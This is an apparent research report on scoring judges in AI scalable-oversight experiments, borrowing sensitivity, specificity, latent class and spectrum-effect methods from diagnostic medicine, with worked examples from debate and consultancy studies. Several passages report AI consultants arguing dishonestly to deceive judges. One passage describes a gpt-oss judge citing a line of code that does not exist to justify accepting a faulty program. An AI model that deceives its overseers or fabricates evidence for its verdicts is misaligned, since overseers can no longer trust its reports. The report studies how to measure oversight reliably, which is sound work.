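# Scoring AI oversight judges whose accuracy depends on the question: spectrum effects and latent class models

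## Scoring a judge when the reference answers may be wrong

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Researchers study it by giving a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, a question, an answer and some argument about that answer, then counting how often the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. They score the judge against a reference label, the answer they treat as right for each question. An expert usually supplies the label, and experts make mistakes. A judge who disagrees with the label may have fallen for a bad argument or may have been right where the expert was wrong, and the raw score does not distinguish between the two.

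Medical researchers have the same difficulty with diagnostic tests. They measure how often a new test misses a disease by comparing it with an older test, which also misses cases. One remedy is the latent class model, which treats each patient's true condition as unobserved. It estimates that condition and every test's error rates from the pattern of agreement between tests. The same model can be applied to judges, but in its usual form it assumes each judge has the same pair of error rates on every question, easy or hard.

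### A question, an argument and a verdict

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges at New York University about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions with an answer key. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right. One question was why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sold small arms to the Cubans. According to the key, he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong alternative was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. An item is one such question together with the answers and arguments that the judge sees.

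In a debate, two people who have read the story each defend a different answer, and the judge sees their arguments and the short passages they quote. Here the debater for the wrong answer had a good line to quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other debater pointed to later scenes in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car and the Cubans complain of a frame-up. The judge began at 50% for each answer, moved to 70% for the wrong one, and finished at 99% for the right one after noticing that the scapegoat evidence came later in the story and that the opponent had not contested it.

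In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one of the two answers without an opponent. That answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the judge can question only the consultant. On the same question, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer repeatedly quoted the "disturbance" line. The judge asked what a defender of the other answer would cite and asked for the opening and the end of the story. The judge then put 60% on the wrong answer, while remarking that the consultant might be hiding something.

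Over 413 sessions, judges were right in 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. When GPT-4 did the arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

Researchers still use this design. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue over pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s constrained an existing market for supersonic aircraft or concentrated on exploratory research. The researchers balanced their human judges so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Under consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is within the noise.

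### Two error rates for a consultancy, one for a debate

A consultancy works like a yes-or-no test. The consultant proposes an answer, and the judge either accepts it or chooses the alternative. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and specificity is the probability that the judge rejects a wrong one. The consultant is honest when the proposed answer is correct and dishonest when it is wrong.

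The distinction between sensitivity and specificity matters in the New York data because overall accuracy, 74% with human consultants and 80% with GPT-4, doesn't show which kind of error judges made more often. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time, so specificity was 60%. Since about half the human consultants were honest, sensitivity must have been about 88%. With GPT-4 as consultant the pattern reversed, with sensitivity at 74% and specificity at 87%. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges often caught it, but that judges who caught no lie from an honest consultant still couldn't be sure there was none.

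Youden's J combines the two rates into one number, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It comes to about 0.48 for the human consultancies and 0.61 for the GPT-4 ones. A judge who accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, and so does a judge who flips a coin. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows what J measures. If a share θ of the answers is correct, the judge accepts on average a share

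$$J\,\theta + (1 - \text{specificity})$$

of them. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. It accepts 30% of a batch in which every answer is wrong and 90% of a batch in which every answer is right. J is the distance between those two figures, 0.6, and it is all the information about the batch that the acceptance rate carries.

The share θ is the base rate, which in medicine goes by the name of prevalence. Plain accuracy depends on it:

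$$\text{accuracy} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta) \times \text{specificity}$$

At a base rate of one half, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* and other consultancy studies set the base rate to one half by design.

 

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reaches the same average by calculation. Random assignment had given some judges more honest consultants than others, so the researchers computed each judge's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect consultants and took the mean. Outside the laboratory, nobody fixes the base rate of honest consultants. If the human consultants in New York had been honest nine times in ten, the same judges would have scored about 85% without being any better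 at catching lies.

Plain accuracy, with chance at 50%, is the natural measure for a debate judge. One number is enough because every item contains one right answer and one wrong one, so choosing the right answer also means rejecting the wrong one. We could define separate rates for items where the first answer is right and items where the second is, but they would differ only if the judge favoured a position, and Carro and colleagues ran each debate in both orders to cancel out any such bias.

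Pairing the answers also removes the effect of a judge's general tendency to believe what it is told. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a baseline called ensembled consultancy, which averages the judge's scores from two separate consultancies, one arguing for each answer. If the judge is too easily persuaded, this raises its scores for both answers, and the excess cancels.

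### What a wrong label does to the score

Even a carefully checked answer key can contain errors. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters, who had read the stories, whether the key was right. The debaters called 10% of the questions arguable and thought the key was probably or definitely wrong on another 3%. The researchers estimated from this that a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. Many evaluations ignore this problem. Lee and colleagues, for instance, say that they treat human evaluation as the truth and leave disagreement between humans to future work.

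Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, 500 correct and 500 wrong. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. The expert who supplies the labels is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, and the expert's mistakes are independent of the judge's.

The expert labels 500 answers "correct", but only 450 of them are. The judge accepts 405 of those 450 and 20 of the 50 wrong answers, 425 in all, so its measured sensitivity is 85%. Among the 500 answers that the expert labels "wrong", the judge rejects 270 of the 450 that are wrong and 5 of the 50 that are actually correct, so its measured specificity is 55%. The expert's errors alone put both measured rates five points below the judge's true rates of 90% and 60%, and lower J from 0.50 to 0.40.

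Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived the general formula. With independent mistakes, measured sensitivity falls short of the true value by

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,(1-\text{specificity of the label})\,J}{\text{share of items that the label marks correct}}$$

and a matching expression holds for specificity. The loss depends on the base rate. If only 200 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the same judge and the same expert would produce a measured sensitivity of about 75% instead of 90%.

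Mistakes that the judge shares with the expert have the opposite effect. In the example with 500 correct and 500 wrong answers, suppose the judge accepts every wrong answer that the expert accepted and rejects every correct answer that the expert rejected, while its overall true error rates stay the same. Measured sensitivity becomes 100% and measured specificity 70%. Measured accuracy is 85%, although true accuracy is 75%. Imperfect labels can therefore make a judge look worse or better than it is, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

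This is a practical problem for debate experiments. The New York researchers told their judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, so a shrewd judge would choose that answer even when it was wrong.

### The constant-error model

A latent class model treats the expert's label as just another vote, with its own sensitivity and specificity to estimate. The simplest version, which this report calls the constant-error model, assumes that each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all items.

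Let π be the base rate, and let $v_j$ equal 1 if judge $j$ accepts the answer and 0 if the judge rejects it. With $R$ judges, the probability of a particular pattern of votes on an item is

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_R)=\pi\prod_{j=1}^{R}Se_j^{\,v_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-v_j}+(1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{R}(1-Sp_j)^{v_j}Sp_j^{\,1-v_j}$$

The first term is the probability that the answer is correct and the judges vote this way, and the second is the probability that the answer is wrong and they vote this way. When all three judges accept, the formula becomes $\pi\,Se_1Se_2Se_3+(1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)(1-Sp_3)$. If $n(v)$ items show pattern $v$, the log-likelihood of the data set is the sum of $n(v)\log P(v)$ over all patterns. The estimates are the values of π, $Se_j$ and $Sp_j$ that maximize this sum.

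Multiplying the judges' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an answer is correct, one judge's error gives no information about another's. Omitting a subscript for the item also assumes that every correct answer is equally easy to accept and every wrong one equally easy to reject. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, lists these as the two defining conditions of the simple latent class model.

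The standard way to find the estimates comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who wanted to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records. Their method starts with a rough guess about each answer, such as a two-thirds chance that it is correct if two of three judges accepted it, and then alternates between two steps. The first step uses these guesses to calculate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, counting an answer with a two-thirds chance as two-thirds of a correct answer and one-third of a wrong one. The second step uses Bayes' rule to recompute the chance that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the votes of judges who now look reliable. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing, a procedure Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

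Swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" throughout, and adjusting every judge's error rates to match, leaves the likelihood unchanged. Analysts resolve this remaining ambiguity by assuming that the judges are, on the whole, better than chance.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analyzed readings by three radiologists who independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. The last column below is calculated from their published estimates using Bayes' rule.

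| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | Chance of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| no | no | yes | 21 | 27% |
| no | yes | no | 59 | 6% |
| no | yes | yes | 11 | 95% |
| yes | no | no | 23 | 27% |
| yes | no | yes | 19 | 99% |
| yes | yes | no | 12 | 95% |
| yes | yes | yes | 34 | over 99.9% |

A lone "yes" from reader 2 is weak evidence of the condition because that reader's estimated false alarm rate is 3.5%, against about 1% for the other two. The model estimates the three readers' sensitivities at 0.77, 0.64 and 0.75. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given higher figures of 0.86, 0.75 and 0.84, partly because each reader's own vote helps to decide the majority. The model's estimates are imprecise, though. Only about 5% of the men had the condition, and the standard errors on the sensitivities range from 0.11 to 0.17.

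### Seven frequencies, seven unknowns

Three judges can produce eight patterns of votes. The eight frequencies must add up to one, so only seven are free to vary. The model also has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and a base rate. It can therefore usually reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, as it does for the radiologists up to rounding, so the perfect fit is no evidence that its assumptions hold. Walter and Irwig point out that their results are also consistent with correlated errors between readers 1 and 3, in which case reader 2 might not be the weak one.

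Two judges give three free frequencies for five unknowns, so estimation needs an outside constraint, such as a second set of items with a different base rate. Four judges give fifteen frequencies for nine unknowns, which leaves six for a test of fit. An oversight study with one human judge, one model judge and one expert label per item effectively has three judges, which give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. Researchers can calculate estimates and standard errors from these votes, but can't check the estimates from the votes alone.

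There are good reasons to check whether judges make related mistakes. Judges who read the same debate can be misled by the same quotation. Some of Carro and colleagues' panels were three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different prior beliefs written into their instructions, and copies of one model probably make related mistakes.

The assumption that error rates are equal on every item is just as hard to believe. Spencer discusses a latent class analysis of 411 burglary and car theft trials in which the judge and the jury each reached a verdict. Spencer doubts the assumption there because cases differ in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence. Questions about spy stories differ in the same ways, and a wrong answer is harder to reject when a line like Pashkov's supports it. The two assumptions also tend to fail together. As Subtil and colleagues note, tests that all detect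 severe cases more easily than mild ones will tend to miss the same patients, which makes their errors dependent.

The spectrum effect occurs when a test's or a judge's accuracy varies between kinds of case. A test set's case mix is its proportions of easy, hard and other kinds of item. When there is a spectrum effect, changing the case mix changes the judge's average sensitivity and specificity, even if the judge treats each item as before.

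## What medical testing found when accuracy differed between patients

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein argued in "Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests" that a clinical study can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease (as summarized by Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*). This challenges the assumption, common among doctors, that a test's sensitivity and specificity are fixed and can be measured once and then applied to any patient.

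In the extreme case, researchers compare hospital patients who have advanced disease with healthy volunteers. Newman and Kohn (2020), in UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, call these groups the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". Almost any test looks good on them. Severe cases inflate sensitivity, which is measured only on people who have the disease. Specificity is measured only on people without the disease, so it depends on what other conditions they have. In Newman and Kohn's example, a blood test for inflammation, used to diagnose appendicitis, gives more false alarms among young women with abdominal pain than among men, because some of the women have inflamed fallopian tubes.

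*Spectrum bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, cites a review in which studies that recruited severe cases and healthy controls overstated the diagnostic odds ratio, a combined measure of accuracy, by a factor of 4.9. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### A urine test in two groups of patients

Lachs and colleagues tested for the problem directly in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992). They studied the dipstick test for urinary tract infection, a strip that changes colour in response to white blood cells or bacterial by-products in urine. Their 366 patients were consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the dipstick test, each doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and an estimated probability of infection. Laboratory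 staff who did not know these estimates then ran the dipstick and a bacterial culture, which served as the reference.

The dipstick caught 92% of infections among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the probability of infection above 50%, and 56% among the other 259. The 56% is imprecise, and the abstract gives its confidence interval as 3% to 79%, though the 3% looks like a misprint for something near 30%. The top of that interval is still below 82%, the bottom of the first group's interval.

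A single sensitivity figure for this test would therefore depend on which patients were in the study. If 80% of the infected patients had typical symptoms and a high prior probability, the overall sensitivity would be 85%. If only 20% did, it would be 63%, even with the same strips and the same laboratory. Willis points out in *Spectrum bias* (2008) that studies tend to report weighted averages over broad populations, and that these averages can be wrong both for an individual patient and for a medical practice with a different mix of patients.

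Errors in the culture could also explain the dipstick result. Like errors in an expert's labels, they lower measured sensitivity most where the base rate is low. In a hypothetical example, the dipstick has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80% in every patient, and the culture detects every infection but also gives a false positive in 5% of uninfected patients. The dipstick's measured sensitivity would then be 90% in a group where 60% are infected and 57% in a group where 5% are. These figures are close to Lachs and colleagues' results, even though the example has no spectrum effect.

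*Reevaluating the true diagnostic accuracy of dipstick tests* has since re-estimated the dipstick's accuracy without treating the usual reference as perfect. It used Bayesian latent class models, which combine the observed test results with prior assumptions about the error rates, and put the sensitivity of the white-cell part of the dipstick at 98%. An earlier meta-analysis of emergency department studies, which used the conventional approach, had put it at 56%. The 98% depends on the model's assumptions, so it is not conclusive, but the gap shows how much of a test's apparent weakness can come from errors in the reference.

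An expert's labels are probably less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones. If a judge agrees with the expert less often on hard questions, the expert's errors may account for some of that drop.

### Accuracy and base rate across thousands of studies

Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined how often accuracy varies with the base rate of disease. They took 23 meta-analyses, each pooling at least ten studies of one test, with 416 studies in total. They left out studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, because the researchers in those studies had set the base rate themselves. For each meta-analysis, they fitted a statistical model relating sensitivity and specificity to the proportion of patients who had the disease.

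Between the lowest and highest base rates in each meta-analysis, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points. The association with base rate was statistically significant in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses (35%), and in all eight, specificity was lower where the disease was more common. One of the largest changes was for CT scans for blood clots in the lungs. As the base rate rose from 25% to 82%, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and estimated specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

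Ten years later, *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. It sorted the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by base rate. The odds that a test caught a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest group as in the lowest, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% in the highest.

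This is strong evidence that accuracy and base rate are correlated, but much weaker evidence about why. Murad and colleagues could not compare the severity of illness across so many studies, and only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews they used discussed the spectrum effect. They list differences in the reference test and in the threshold for a positive result as other possible causes.

### Why the base rate is a marker

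Adding more healthy people to a study can't change a test's sensitivity. If sensitivity differs between a place where a disease is common and one where it is rare, the sick people in the two places must differ, or the researchers must be measuring them differently.

One reason accuracy differs between patients is that many diseases are defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of diabetes, where the threshold for fasting blood glucose is 7.0 mmol/L. Because every measurement has some error, a person whose true level is 7.1 may well get a reading below 7.0, while a person at 12 almost never will. Misclassification is therefore concentrated near the threshold, on both sides.

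Suppose the average glucose level in a population is low. The few people with diabetes are mostly just above the threshold, so the test misses many of them, and most healthy people are far below it, so false alarms are rare. If the whole distribution shifts upward, more people have diabetes and more of them have it severely, so sensitivity rises. The remaining healthy people are closer to the threshold, so specificity falls. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated such a shift, from a base rate of about 2% to one of about 50%, and sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points. They moved in the same directions in Murad and colleagues' data.

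A second simulation used a population with two separate humps, one of clearly healthy people and one of clearly sick people. When 20% of people had the disease, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-hump population at the same base rate. So the base rate alone was not enough to predict the test's performance.

Referral also links base rate to case mix. Family doctors send the more worrying patients to specialists, so specialist clinics see more disease, more severe disease, and more people who have suspicious symptoms but are healthy. Elie and Coste's 2008 paper, *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, gives a clear example from a French study of the Pap smear, which detects abnormal cells in the cervix. Of the 1,781 women, 1,320 had come for routine screening, and the other 461 were at referral clinics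 because an earlier smear had looked abnormal.

| Setting | Women with abnormal tissue | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 70% | 94% |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 93% | 60% |

Some of this difference came from the people who read the slides. When pathologists reread them without knowing the woman's history or where the slide came from, specificity at the referral clinics rose from 60% to 77%, and sensitivity fell from 93% to 89%. The original readers had apparently called more smears abnormal because they expected to find disease in referred women. Judges in oversight experiments may also let their expectations influence their verdicts if they know, or guess, how often a consultant is honest.

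A higher base rate doesn't always mean more severe disease. Newman and Kohn give the example of prostate cancer where doctors screen widely with blood tests. Screening finds many small tumours, so recorded cancer is more common but milder on average, and a physical examination misses a larger share of it. To predict how accuracy will change, we need to know what kinds of cases make up the base rate.

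### When a difference between groups becomes a bias

Many authors call this variation "spectrum bias", but Mulherin and Miller (2002) argued for "spectrum effect". In their view, the dipstick really does work better in patients with obvious symptoms, so finding a difference is not an error. They recommend stratifying, or reporting accuracy separately for each group. Bias arises, they argue, only when someone ignores the variation and applies one average figure to everybody. Usher-Smith and colleagues use "spectrum effect" for the same reason.

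Goehring and colleagues, whose work Elie and Coste extend, proposed a test for when the variation matters. It uses likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result should shift our belief. For a judge who accepts or rejects answers, the positive likelihood ratio is

$$LR_+ = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

This is how many times more often the judge accepts a correct answer than a wrong one. Multiplying it by the prior odds that the answer is correct gives the odds after an acceptance. The negative likelihood ratio does the same for a rejection:

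$$LR_- = \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Goehring and colleagues call a spectrum effect a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios also differ between groups, because the same test result should then lead to different conclusions in different groups.

The distinction makes sense when sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% on one kind of question, and a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85% on another. The positive likelihood ratio is 6 in both cases, so an acceptance is equally strong evidence on either kind of question.

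The negative ratios in this example are 0.44 and 0.12, though, so a rejection is much stronger evidence on the second kind of question. This is unavoidable. The two ratios together determine both error rates, since the definitions can be solved to give

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{LR_+ - 1}{LR_+ - LR_-}$$

and sensitivity then follows from $LR_+$. If both likelihood ratios were exactly the same in two groups, sensitivity and specificity would have to be the same too. A spectrum effect with no spectrum bias at all is therefore impossible, except for a judge who is no better than chance, for whom both ratios equal 1 whatever the error rates. In practice the criterion asks whether the change in the ratios is small enough to ignore, or too small to detect.

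In the Pap smear study, Elie and Coste fitted regression models to separate the influence of several characteristics. In the routine readings, age affected sensitivity and specificity but had no significant effect on the likelihood ratios, so they classed it as an effect without a bias. Before adjustment for other characteristics, however, the positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 for women under 35 and 6.8 for older women. With only 355 diseased women, the study could have missed a real difference of that size, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that there was no bias.

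The positive likelihood ratio can also change when sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. The smear's sensitivity was higher in the referral setting than in the screening setting and its specificity was lower, while its positive likelihood ratio dropped from 12.3 in screening to 2.3 in referral. The ratio for the lung scans fell from about 25 at the lowest base rate to 2.35 at the highest.

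### Easy questions and hard questions

An answer about why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans is either right or wrong, whereas a patient can be slightly above the threshold for diabetes. One might conclude that the spectrum effect occurs only with diseases that come in degrees.

A test's accuracy can vary between patients even when the condition is simply present or absent. A pregnancy test, for example, detects a pregnancy of three months more reliably than one of a few days. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that such a test would look better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some of the women would be in the earliest stages. Similarly, when a question about a story has a definite answer, some wrong answers are easier to detect than others. One may contradict the first page, while another may rest on a real quotation that only a later scene undercuts.

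When a disease is defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, shifting the population upward moves the sick away from the threshold and the healthy toward it, so sensitivity and specificity tend to move in opposite directions. There is no reason to expect this pattern with harder questions. If a story is confusing, the judge will find it harder to recognize a correct answer and to reject a wrong one, so both rates will fall.

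A judge might have sensitivity and specificity of 95% each on easy questions and 65% each on hard ones. The last row of the table shows what a researcher would report from a test set with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| Questions | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted answer is correct, base rate 50% | The same, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
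| Easy | 95% | 19 | 95% | 83% |
| Hard | 65% | 1.9 | 65% | 32% |
| Equal mix | 80% | 4 | 80% | 50% |

The pooled ratio of 4 is correct for the batch as a whole but wrong for every question in it. It greatly understates how informative the judge's acceptance is on easy questions, and it makes a weak signal on hard questions look fairly good. If only 20% of the answers are correct, a supervisor relying on the pooled ratio would think that an accepted answer to a hard question had an even chance of being right, when the true chance is about one in three. Seven out of eight wrong answers that the judge accepts come from the hard half.

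In medicine too, sensitivity and specificity can both fall when a study includes hard cases among patients with and without the condition. Newman and Kohn compare three studies of bedside ultrasound scans that emergency physicians used to look for blood clots in the deep veins. In two of the studies, with 146 patients in total, sensitivity was 100% and pooled specificity was 95%. The researchers had recruited patients when it was convenient and may have left out those whose scans were ambiguous. In the third study, researchers enrolled 183 consecutive patients and required the physician to call every scan positive or negative. Sensitivity was 70% and specificity was 89%, giving a positive likelihood ratio of about 6, compared with 20 in the first two studies.

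Researchers who build test sets for judges often remove ambiguous items. The New York debate researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes the questions on which careful readers disagree, and a judge would probably do worse on those. Newman and Kohn describe the medical equivalent, excluding patients whose diagnosis is still uncertain after the reference test, and expect it to inflate both sensitivity and specificity.

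A judge's sensitivity and specificity can also move in opposite directions. An eloquent consultant may persuade a judge to accept more of both correct and incorrect answers, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, as lowering the threshold does for a blood test. In New York, judges had higher sensitivity and lower specificity with human consultants than with GPT-4. The positive likelihood ratio was still not stable, at 2.2 with human consultants and 5.7 with GPT-4.

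The base rate may be a marker for judges as well. An experimenter who assigns more consultants to argue for correct answers raises the base rate without changing any item, so sensitivity and specificity should stay the same, provided the judges don't notice. Switching to a better AI model to produce the answers also raises the base rate, because more of the answers are correct, but the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. Specificity would then fall as the base rate rose, as it did in Murad and colleagues' medical studies, and a specificity measured on the older model's mistakes would be too high for the new model's.

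## Checking whether a judge's accuracy changes with the question and the argument

Lachs and colleagues looked for a spectrum effect in the dipstick by sorting cases into groups and comparing accuracy between them. A researcher can do much the same with a judge's verdicts, sorting them by the difficulty of the question, by whether the argument defended a right or a wrong answer, and by the strength of that argument. Published experiments contain a good deal of evidence about arguments and prior beliefs, but very little about difficulty.

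### Building the table

The check needs items whose answers we can trust independently of the judge, such as programming problems with sound tests or puzzles with a single solution. Each verdict gets a spreadsheet row recording the item, the judge, whether the answer was correct, how hard the question was, who wrote the argument and what the judge decided. Counting the rows gives a table like the one below, which uses invented numbers for 400 consultancies, 50 in each cell, with 95% intervals in brackets.

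| Question | Consultant | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Weaker model | 94% (84–98) | 92% (81–97) |
| Easy | Stronger model | 96% (87–99) | 88% (76–94) |
| Hard | Weaker model | 68% (54–79) | 70% (56–81) |
| Hard | Stronger model | 82% (69–90) | 48% (35–61) |

Over all 400 verdicts, this judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 74.5%. Neither figure describes any row well. The judge accepted 51 wrong answers, 26 of them on hard questions where the stronger consultant defended the answer.

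In a consultancy, the consultant argues for the right answer exactly when the proposed answer is correct, so the last two columns already separate arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones. A debate judge hears both sides, so the useful features in a debate are the order of the speeches and the relative strength of the two debaters.

Researchers have to measure argument strength and question difficulty without using the verdicts of the judge being scored. If they call an argument strong because it convinced the judge, strong arguments will convince the judge by definition. The identity of the model that wrote the argument is a safer measure of its strength.

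The intervals use Wilson's formula, which behaves well for small cells and for rates close to 0 or 1. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ verdicts is right, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. Comparing two cells by eye can mislead. On hard questions the intervals for 70% and 48% overlap, but the interval for the difference between them runs from about 3 to 39 points and excludes zero. It's the difference that we want to know about, so that is what we should put an interval on.

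The formula is for independent verdicts. Verdicts may not be independent if several judges rule on the same item or one judge sees it in several formats. In that case, the researcher can instead resample whole items at random many times and measure how much the result varies.

### One-sided defences and critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weak model label a stronger model's work correctly. These labels could serve as rewards in training, where accepting a wrong answer would reward the stronger model for flawed work. The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Programs were checked with hidden tests, and puzzle answers had to match the target grid exactly.

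The stronger model proposed a solution. In one condition, the judge saw only that solution. In another, the model also defended it, a format called open consultancy because the model chooses which answer to argue for. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The sensitivities and specificities below are calculated from the published shares of errors and are approximate for the programming tasks.

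| Judge and task | What the judge saw | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | Answer alone | 65% | 60% |
| | Answer and defence | 96% | 30% |
| | Debate | 99% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | Answer alone | 94% | 35% |
| | Answer and defence | 95% | 39% |
| | Debate | 95% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | Answer alone | 95% | 60% |
| | Answer and defence | 93% | 58% |
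| | Debate | 95% | 58% |

With Opus 4.5 as judge, hearing a defence raised sensitivity and lowered specificity by about 30 points each. Youden's J barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.26, whereas debate doubled it to 0.52. The defence made the judge more likely to accept answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Accuracy still rose from 63% to 70%, because 60% of the proposed answers were correct, which favours a judge that accepts more of them.

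Only 47 of the puzzle answers were wrong, so the intervals on specificity are wide, at 19% to 44% after a defence and 39% to 67% after a debate. The same answers appear in both conditions, which makes the comparison more precise than those intervals suggest. The combined accuracy score that Elasky and colleagues used was 15.7 points higher for debate than for consultancy, with an interval from 6 to 26.

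The critic sharply raised specificity for Qwen3.5-35B but had no effect on it for gpt-oss-20B. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, the critic classified answers clearly better than the judge did when the judge saw only the answer, while in the other two the critic did no better.

Judges also differed in how they responded to objections. One programming problem required a special answer when the input was zero, and the critic pointed out that the proposed program got that case wrong. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table showing that the program handled zero correctly, cited a line of code that did not exist, and accepted the program. In a sample of gpt-oss's correct verdicts, the share in which it did some checking of its own fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. Claude Opus classified these transcripts and no person checked its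 classifications, so the exact percentages are doubtful, but the drop is large.

A judge who relies on a critic will tend to fail on the items where the critic fails. On the puzzles, the critic rejected 49% of the wrong answers and the judge 53%. If a latent class model counts the critic's stance and the judge's verdict as two votes, assuming that their errors are independent would be unsafe.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a counterpart study with human judges. It recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-4, which answered 75% of them correctly. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it freely, and the other half went straight to the conversation.

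Reading both arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. A single accuracy figure would not show this, because when the model is right 75% of the time, a 15-point gain on its wrong answers cancels out a 5-point loss on its right ones. A participant who always deferred to GPT-4 would score 75% without catching any of its wrong answers, a specificity of zero.

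In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching the web, and one group also received guidance from the model on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Checking should lower confidence in wrong answers, so this result suggests that judges may have low specificity, meaning they reject too few wrong answers.

### What the judge believed beforehand

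Carro and colleagues asked their judges for an answer before and after the debate, so they could count changes of mind in each direction. Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

They also compared judges who started with a true belief about the general topic with judges who started with a false one, such as the belief that no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Human judges brought their own beliefs, while the model judges in the table below received theirs as an instruction. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the true belief and once with the false one.

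| Judge | Format | Accuracy before and after, true belief | Accuracy before and after, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| People | Consultancy | 60% → 58% | 38% → 34% |
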